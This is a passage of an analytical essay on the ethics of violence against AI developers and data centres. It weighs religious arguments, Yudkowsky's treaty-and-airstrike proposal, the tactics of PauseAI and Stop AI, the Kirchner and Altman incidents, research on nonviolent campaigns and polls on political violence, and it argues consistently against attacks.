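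Few people besides strict pacifists would condemn the plot against Hitler, so a believer's more plausible response to these cases is to admit an exception to the rule and explain what made it one. Hitler was already murdering millions of people. He had abolished every lawful means of removing him, and his personal power was so great that his death might have ended the war. None of this is true of an AI developer, who runs or works for a company that a legislature can regulate.

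Bonhoeffer's willingness to accept guilt cannot extend the exception to developers. People who are wrong about the danger can also say they are ready to bear guilt for humanity's sake. Michael Bray, an American pastor who went to prison over the bombing of abortion clinics, invoked Bonhoeffer's example, according to Mark Juergensmeyer's *Terror in the Mind of God*. Hitler's actions gave Bonhoeffer good grounds for his decision, and being equally sincere would not give someone else those grounds.

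### Tucker Carlson and the data centres

The broadcaster Tucker Carlson has come closer than any other prominent religious conservative to calling for violence against AI, although he spoke about machines, not developers. In an April 2024 conversation covered in The Christian Post's *6 highlights from Joe Rogan's interview with Tucker Carlson*, Rogan predicted that digital life would surpass humanity, and Carlson asked, "why not just blow up the data centers?" According to All Israel News' *'People will worship AI as a god,' Tucker Carlson warns*, he said that if AI threatened humanity, people had "a moral obligation to murder it immediately" and need not feel bad because it was not alive.

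Carlson also suggested hitting data centres with nuclear weapons. Mediaite's *Tucker Carlson Completely Dismisses Darwin's Theory of Evolution* reports that Rogan laughed and Carlson replied, "No, I'm serious." Only governments have nuclear weapons, so this part of the proposal was not advice to private citizens. But he did not say who should blow up the data centres by other means.

Carlson's reasons were partly religious. He believes that God created human beings distinctly, and he expects people to worship AI as a god. But he based the supposed duty to destroy AI on the danger that it would kill or enslave people, so a secular person could make the same argument.

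Aquinas would treat the destruction of a machine differently from a killing. He says that someone who kills another man's ox commits theft or robbery, not homicide, because the wrong is to the owner. Bombing an empty data centre would likewise be a crime against property. But data centres have staff, and hospitals may depend on them, so a bomber could easily be guilty of homicide through carelessness. A nuclear weapon would certainly kill people nearby. Carlson also assumes that AI cannot feel when he says that nobody need feel bad, and people who worry about digital minds would not accept that assumption.

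More recently, Carlson has criticised data centres without calling for anyone to destroy them. On October 30, 2026, he compared them to a prison whose inmates have to pay for it, and complained that they would leave people without jobs or autonomy. He then asked, "How about I overthrow the government now?" (Kaloi, 2026, *Tucker Carlson Goes on Wild Rant Against Data Centers*). In context, he was being sarcastic.

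No religious body seems to have made a widely reported statement about the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. The Catholic bishop of Harrisburg condemned an arson attack on the Pennsylvania governor's residence within about a day in April 2025, according to National Catholic Register's *Catholic Leaders in Pennsylvania Pray for Governor After Arson Attack*. But that fire badly damaged a house where the governor's family had been asleep, while the fire at Altman's home burned part of a gate. Silence about the later attack is therefore poor evidence that religious leaders approved of it.

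Religious leaders' general statements against violence already cover attacks on AI developers. In Maryknoll Office for Global Concerns' *Faith Leaders Denounce Political Violence* (2025), leaders from several denominations and the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, affirm that every person bears God's image and has a dignity that no one can take away. Many believers cite the same doctrine when they object to artificial minds, and it also protects the people trying to build them.

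## Lawful force, nonviolence and responsibility for warnings

Most of the religious rules on killing reserve deadly force for public authorities. Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to God. He wants governments to ban superintelligence and acknowledges that a ban would involve force, since police eventually act against people who keep breaking a law. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that this force differs from an attack on a developer because people can predict and avoid it.

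*Lawful force* is force that a public authority uses under known rules, so people can foresee and avoid it. Someone who pays her taxes knows that nobody will shoot her for tax evasion. In a well-run country, such force comes from a few sources, such as the nation, the state and the city, and almost anyone can learn their rules. Yudkowsky accepts that lawful force can be unjust, and that a bullet does the same damage whoever fires it. A law that takes two-thirds of a peasant's harvest is a bad law, but the peasant can at least avoid being shot by handing over the grain.

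An attacker cannot claim that his violence, like lawful force, is avoidable, because he cannot promise that a developer who resigns will be safe from other attackers. One attacker may want a pause in AI, another an end to all computing, and an admirer of Kaczynski an end to industry. No developer could satisfy all of them. A legislature can also make foolish demands, but it makes the same demand of everyone, and voters can replace it.

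A foreseeable law can still be far too harsh. The protest group Stop AI once proposed life imprisonment for anyone who exceeded a cap on the computing power of neural networks, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Companies had already trained dozens of models above the proposed cap. The group later deleted the proposal.

### A treaty enforced by airstrike

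Yudkowsky first set out his plan for governments in a 2023 article for TIME magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the largest computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the limit as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was what it took to prevent large training runs.

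VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten such countries with nuclear weapons. Running a risk of nuclear war is different from threatening to start one, but a hurried reader could easily confuse them. In his 2026 restatement, Yudkowsky rules out using nuclear weapons first and says a conventional missile would be enough.

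The restatement also gives a simpler description of the treaty, in which governments would gather the expensive chips that large AI systems need into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. Yudkowsky imagines North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs by his account, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. He thinks diplomats should tell its government that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the data centre if it stays open. He wants the threat to be blunt because wars have started when a leader misread a polite one. His examples are Hitler's invasion of Poland in 1939 and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

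The obvious danger is that an airstrike could start the war it was meant to make unnecessary. One reader who discussed *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the plan made sense for someone who was 99% sure of doom, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put the chance below 20%. The overall chance of doom does not settle the matter, however. What counts is how much a strike would lower that chance, and how likely it would be to cause a nuclear war. Suppose such a war would kill 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people, and a strike would lower the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points. Counting only people alive today, the strike would break even if it carried a 16% chance of war:

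0.10 × 8 billion lives = 0.16 × 5 billion lives = 800 million lives

So even someone who put the chance of doom at 20% could support a strike that halved it, provided the chance of war was below 16%. But a strike on a data centre in China might well carry a higher chance of war than that, and it would achieve little if similar data centres were running elsewhere. The case for a strike therefore depends on a ban that already works almost everywhere, and Yudkowsky says he was writing about protecting such a ban.

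Other readers pointed out that Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so these cases provide little evidence about the effects of attacking a country that has them. Some historians also think the 1981 raid led Saddam Hussein to pursue a bomb more seriously and in secret.

Another reader objected that attacking a country that never signed a treaty is not enforcing the treaty. International law supports this objection, because a treaty does not bind countries that stay out of it, and the United Nations Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid. Without the council's approval, or a much broader definition of self-defence than most lawyers accept, the airstrike would be illegal, though foreseeable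 and avoidable.

Defenders of the plan compare AI to biological weapons. If a country refused to sign the Biological Weapons Convention and then openly bred plague, they argue, its neighbours would try diplomacy first, then sanctions, and force only if both failed. The comparison works only if most governments come to believe that a large training run is as dangerous as plague. If they did, they could also cut off an offending country's supply of chips, which might make an airstrike unnecessary.

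### When the state breaks its own rules

Yudkowsky limits his account of lawful force to "a high-functioning ideal state", and acknowledges that not every country is one. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that the government is always the predictable side. The reader's example was the English Parliament, which went to war with Charles I in the 1640s, claiming to defend laws the king had broken. The reader argued that Parliament's force was legitimate because Parliament kept to those norms, not because it was already part of the state.

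Governments today also use force that nobody could foresee. In 2020 police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor in her own home during a night raid, and no rule she could have followed would have protected her. By Yudkowsky's definition, that was not lawful force, even though police officers used it. His distinction is therefore between force that follows rules and force that does not. Governments are the usual source of the first kind, but they sometimes use the second.

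The same reader drew a more dangerous conclusion, that when people have no other recourse, nobody should expect or even hope that sane people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. Parliament's example does not support this, because Parliament was an assembly that levied taxes and answered to at least some voters. The American revolutionaries, whom other readers mentioned, formed a congress and justified their revolt by appealing to rights under English law. A man who attacks a developer on his own has no comparable body to restrain him. Opponents of AI in the United States also have other recourse, as the November 2026 elections showed. The reader's argument would be harder to dismiss in a dictatorship racing to build superintelligence, although the government could still replace any developer who died.

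### PauseAI and Stop AI

The two best-known protest groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, both forbid violence but disagree about breaking the law. PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* requires protesters to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey all applicable laws and cooperate with the police. It calls violence "the quickest way to undermine our message". Volunteers may stand outside an office with signs but may not lock its doors or keep its staff from going to work.

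UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organisation, told Goldman, "I kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). Kirchner and Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024. The group follows the American scholar Gene Sharp, whose catalogue of nonviolent methods includes sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately going to jail.

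Members of Stop AI have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. On August 14, 2026, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, began a seven-day jail term for one of these protests. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) describes her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Police had booked Reichstadter into jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI, so this seems to mean she was the first to serve a sentence.

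Kaufmyn's protest is compatible with respect for lawful force because she acted openly, threatened nobody and accepted a penalty she could foresee. In his 1963 letter from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, Martin Luther King Jr. defended civil disobedience on the condition that people who break an unjust law do it openly and are willing to accept the penalty. The comparison is imperfect because a law against locking people out of their office is reasonable. Stop AI breaks it to draw attention to a different wrong, and OpenAI's staff never agreed to bear the inconvenience.

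Research on climate protest suggests that illegal but nonviolent tactics can help groups that reject them. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London. Researchers who surveyed about 1,400 people before and after found that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, had risen by almost three percentage points. PauseAI might likewise gain from protests it forbids its volunteers to join. But Just Stop Oil caused enormous traffic jams and was on the news every night, whereas Stop AI, according to Techdirt, had four full-time members and about 15 volunteers when a reporter counted them.

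### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

Kirchner had repeatedly promised in public to remain nonviolent. He was also under great strain. He believed that AI would soon kill everyone, and often spoke of his fear for his sister. In an October 2024 interview, he said that a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone will be dead soon. This attitude is a problem for Yudkowsky's account of lawful force, because the threat of prison deters only people who expect a future outside it.

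In November 2025 Kirchner argued with other members of Stop AI over the wording of material for a demonstration. He later demanded access to the group's money. Matthew Hall, the group's recently elected leader, refused. Hall says Kirchner punched him several times in the head. According to the group, Kirchner also renounced nonviolence, which made Hall fear that Kirchner would buy a weapon and use it against AI company employees.

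His colleagues kept him away from the money, expelled him and told the police about their concerns. They also met him, and he accepted responsibility for the assault. On Friday, November 21, he missed a court hearing about an earlier protest. Members found his home in Oakland unlocked, with his laptop and phone still inside. They warned security staff at the major AI companies and issued a public statement. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices that day. Callers told police he had threatened to go there and "murder people".

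Campaigners outside Stop AI also acted. David Krueger, an AI researcher who warns about extinction, called AI companies to alert their security teams. PauseAI disavowed Kirchner, and John Sherman, who had interviewed him for a podcast, publicly begged him not to hurt anyone. A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest because he missed the hearing. Goldman reports that he was still missing in mid-April 2026. Almost everything known about his intentions comes from former colleagues, and no court has tested it.

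An article in City Journal argues that Stop AI's ideas gave a troubled man a moral reason to kill, but credits the group with publicising his disappearance and alerting the police. Both judgements may be right. The group's pledge of nonviolence did not bind its founder, but it gave the other members a clear point at which to stop protecting a friend, and they reported him to the police within days.

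Stop AI had been less careful about what its founders wrote. In September 2024 one of them, Reichstadter, posted that if people treated AI developers with reasonable precaution, "many would have a bullet put through their head". Although he did not tell anyone to shoot, describing shooting as a reasonable precaution weakened the group's rule against violence. Reichstadter left in 2025, and the current leaders say they are committed to nonviolence in both words and actions.

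### How often nonviolent campaigns succeed

Members of Stop AI liked to cite *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Chenoweth and Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or break away from a country. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its full goal within a year of its peak and had clearly helped to cause that result. By this measure, 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

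They attribute the difference mainly to the number of participants. Parents, pensioners and cautious people will join a march or a strike but not a guerrilla army, so the average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members and the average violent one about 50,000. Soldiers and police officers are also more likely to have relatives in a large and varied crowd, and may then refuse to fire on it.

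Other scholars have challenged these findings in several ways:

- **Classification.** Many campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan called nonviolent included riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) studied 103 countries that were not democracies and found that riots often preceded political liberalisation.
- **Selection.** People may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, in which case violent campaigns would fail more often whatever tactics they used. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for this by comparing similar regimes, but no adjustment can remove the doubt entirely.
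- **Decline.** Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010. Only 8% of violent ones had, so nonviolence kept its advantage even as both methods became less effective.

One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argued that violent groups that win can hide or excuse what they did, and that researchers have little incentive to publish evidence that violence works. Another replied that Yudkowsky had limited his claim mainly to countries with functioning police, which excludes most famous revolutions. A third, who had reviewed studies of protests, was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones do not. He was only 40% confident that violent protests backfire, which is a useful correction to campaigners who treat a backlash as certain.

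Krueger, who thinks nonviolence is generally more effective, points out that Chenoweth and Stephan studied struggles for independence or a change of regime. People who want to stop superintelligence are asking existing governments for a policy. He expects nonviolence to matter even more in that case, but the study's success rates, 53% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones, are not evidence for that.

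Studies of narrower goals are more relevant to the question. Omar Wasow (2020) found that nonviolent Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 raised the Democratic vote in nearby counties by about 2%. He also found that violent protests probably moved enough white voters towards the Republicans to decide the 1968 presidential election. Riots do not always have this effect. Other political scientists found that local voters became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot.

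A riot in which thousands of people express a grievance is very different from a planned attack on an executive. The most relevant evidence may be Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), which examined 28 groups that the US government had designated as terrorist. Together they had 42 policy objectives and achieved 7% of them. Groups that attacked mainly civilians consistently failed. The sample is small and limited to groups notorious enough to be officially listed, but the findings do not support attacking civilians as a way to change policy.

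### Whether damaging property is violence

Some activists say that smashing a machine is not violence, because machines cannot be hurt. Krueger sees one good reason for keeping the narrow definition, which is that English has no other word for violence against people alone. He nevertheless counts damage to property as violence, for three reasons:

1. Many other people do. A movement that the public sees as violent will not save its reputation by arguing about definitions.
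2. Attacks on property can escalate, because the law often lets people use proportionate force to defend what they own.
3. Attacks on property can injure people. It is hard to set fire to a building without endangering anyone.

He illustrates the first reason with the environmental movement. A few activists burned buildings or drove metal spikes into trees, which can injure loggers and sawmill workers. Nearly all environmentalists were peaceful, but these acts were enough to put the word "ecoterrorist" into common use.

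The Berlin power cuts support Krueger's third reason, since an attack on cables left thousands of homes without heat in winter. His first reason is about reputation and would no longer apply if the public changed its mind. Someone could accept his advice but not his definition, forbidding both kinds of attack while recognising that burning an empty shed is much less serious than burning an occupied house. Krueger himself would not call graffiti violence, because it does not involve force.

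### Blame for the attack on Altman's home

After the firebomb attack in April 2026, critics blamed the people who had been predicting extinction. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Garry Tan, who runs the startup funder Y Combinator, calls the attack "the predictable endpoint" of an ideology. He argues that wealthy donors paid for the predictions, newspapers repeated them to attract readers, and politicians made them respectable. Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of the attack, had described himself in a college essay as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. In Tan's view, the campaigners presented him with a choice between one life and all of humanity.

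Tan emphasizes Moreno-Gama's links to PauseAI, saying that he held six "community roles" on its Discord chat server. PauseAI says he was never a member and posted 34 messages in two years, none of them an explicit call for violence. Both accounts may be true, since a Discord role can be just a label attached to a user's name. In December 2025, he wrote in one of his messages that it was "time to actually act". Campaigners often use similar words before a march, so the message may look ominous only in hindsight.

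Some of Tan's evidence is weaker than it looks. He quotes Yudkowsky's statement that the most likely result of building superhuman AI is that everyone will die, and adds, "Not probably. Not maybe", although "most likely" does mean "probably". Tan also cites a spokesman for the Center for AI Safety, John Sherman, who said on a podcast that people should walk to the laboratories and burn them down. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the centre parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips of the remark surfaced. Sherman said he regretted his words and had meant that the public would want to shut the laboratories down.

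Tan's best point is that Yudkowsky usually argues against attacking anyone by saying that an attack would not work. Tan concludes that Yudkowsky's restraint is strategic and not moral. That conclusion is unfair to Yudkowsky, who also writes that he wants Altman to live without fear of violence and to survive along with everyone else. He says he stresses futility because some readers will not trust a campaigner's morals. But Moreno-Gama's stated objection to killing Altman was also practical, and if prosecutors are right, it did not restrain him for long. Campaigners who believe that killing developers would also be wrong have good reason to say so whenever they argue that it would not work.

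Campaigners reply, as Yudkowsky does to the taunts, that the risk of someone misusing a belief does not make it false. But campaigners may still be partly responsible for what their listeners do, because a true warning can be reckless, as when someone shouts about a real fire in a way that causes a stampede.

Yudkowsky accepts some responsibility. He says leaders should ask their followers to behave, but cannot succeed every time, because some people in any large population are mentally ill. He argues that if the risk of inspiring such a person were reason enough not to give a warning, nobody could criticise any powerful company. He also says AI is already dangerous enough that the freedom to criticise it matters a great deal, citing Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser.

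The evidence gives him some support. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. That is well over 150 million adults, and only a handful have attacked anyone over it. Transformer points out that the climate movement has also warned of catastrophe for decades, with few attacks on oil executives. These comparisons show that fear alone seldom makes people violent. Frightening language may still contribute to violence, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it.

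People who blame AI developers for risking other people's lives should judge their own speech by the same standard. Like McMahan's careful driver, someone who publishes a terrifying forecast imposes a small risk on others, in this case the people it names. The warning may be well worth that risk if it is accurate and helps prevent a disaster. But the person giving it should still take precautions, such as keeping to the evidence and not calling developers murderers.

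Stop AI has not always done so. It described its blockades as an attempt to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone". The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article, asked publicly in December 2024 whether the group was creating the next Unabomber. She argues that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people who are looking for a purpose, even when nobody tells them to be violent. Kirchner's case fits her description better than Moreno-Gama's, because Stop AI was the centre of Kirchner's life, whereas Moreno-Gama stopped posting on its forum once he learned that talking about violence would get him banned.

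Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". A group that bans everyone who asks about violence protects its reputation but loses the chance to offer them that alternative or talk them out of violence.

### Warnings from AI executives

Tan directs his criticism at campaigners, but AI executives have made similar predictions. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) cites Elon Musk, who called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization", and Altman, who told US senators that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, thinks such talk can feed the apocalyptic urgency that Lubrano finds in attackers. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting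 rapid technological change — with violence* quotes the extremism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage as saying that nobody needs ideologues to radicalise people against AI because "the tech CEOs are doing a pretty good case".

A warning may be even more alarming from an executive. A frightened listener can dismiss a campaigner as a crank, but will find it harder to dismiss the person building the system, especially if that person keeps building it.

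Abrams wants executives to be open about the risks but to avoid "doomerism" and keep to the facts. This is good advice against exaggeration, but it offers less help to an executive who believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, because stating that figure calmly would still frighten people. Withholding it would deprive the public of information it needs to decide what to allow.

Several researchers put more weight on whether people have a peaceful way to influence decisions. Mauro Lubrano told Goldman that the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. He thinks it is wrong to blame the attack on the mere existence of groups like PauseAI, and recommends engaging with them. Veilleux-Lepage told The National that technology executives often mistake regulation for a concession to extremists. He defended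 temporarily halting data centre construction in New York while officials study the effects on water and the environment, because the halt makes someone answerable for the decision.

If this explanation is right, ignoring peaceful critics also contributes to violence, and the companies that lobby against every rule share some of the blame. Moreno-Gama may have felt that nobody was listening, but he still had peaceful options, because his country had elections, legal protest groups and politicians who were already proposing to regulate AI.

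Better security for executives could also shift the danger onto other people. The Soufan Center (2026) reports that Veilleux-Lepage expects attackers to turn to easier targets, such as local officials who approve data centres and have no bodyguards. In its own monitoring, The Soufan Center found that most violent rhetoric about data centres threatens the buildings, but that local officials are often targets of abuse.

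### What polls show about tolerance of violence

Surveys about political violence in general give very different results depending on the question. In autumn 2025, 30% of Americans agreed that people may have to resort to violence to get the country back on track, up 11 percentage points from April 2024 (Montanaro, 2025, *Agreement that political violence may be necessary to right the country grows*). But in a YouGov poll from September 2025, only 11% said that violence can sometimes be justified to achieve political goals, and 72% said it never is (RealClearPolling, *Polls Show Rising Number of Americans Justify Political Violence*). The first question invites people to imagine a desperate future, while the second is about a principle.

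According to Claremont McKenna College's summary of the autumn 2025 Harvard Youth Poll, 39% of Americans aged 18 to 29 accepted political violence in at least one of five situations. The most common, chosen by 28%, was a government violating individual rights. Many supporters of the American Revolution would have given the same answer, so it is weak evidence of how young Americans view attacks on businesspeople.

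A more closely related poll, conducted by Emerson College in December 2024, asked 1,000 registered voters about the killing of a health insurance company's chief executive. Overall, 17% considered the killer's actions acceptable, compared with 41% of voters under 30. Baptist News Global likewise reports that about four in ten young people thought the killing justified.

In a 2025 survey that Beliefnet describes, 31.6% of respondents said murdering Elon Musk would be at least somewhat justified, and 38.5% said the same about President Trump. Musk runs an AI company, but he was also cutting government programmes for Trump at the time. The answers about Musk therefore probably reflect anger about politics more than fear of AI.

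It may also overstate that anger. When RMG Research asked Americans whether attacks on Tesla, Musk's car company, and its vehicles were justified, 19% said yes, 70% said no and 11% were unsure, according to The Daily Signal. More people are unlikely to approve of murdering Musk than of vandalising his company's cars. The murder figure is more likely higher because it counted everyone who chose "somewhat", while the Tesla question was a plain yes or no. Sean Westwood and colleagues (2022) found that vague questions and inattentive respondents inflate many estimates of support for political violence.

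It is much easier to show that people dislike AI executives than that they tolerate violence against them. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 69% said they did not trust Altman to act responsibly on AI. Some people cheered the attack on his home, including an Instagram user, quoted by Transformer, who commented under the news to ask where to contribute to the suspect's bail. Such comments come from people who chose to respond to a shocking story, so they cannot show how common the attitude is. People can also approve of an attack online or in a survey without being willing to carry one out, and the share who would is far too small for a poll of 1,000 to measure.
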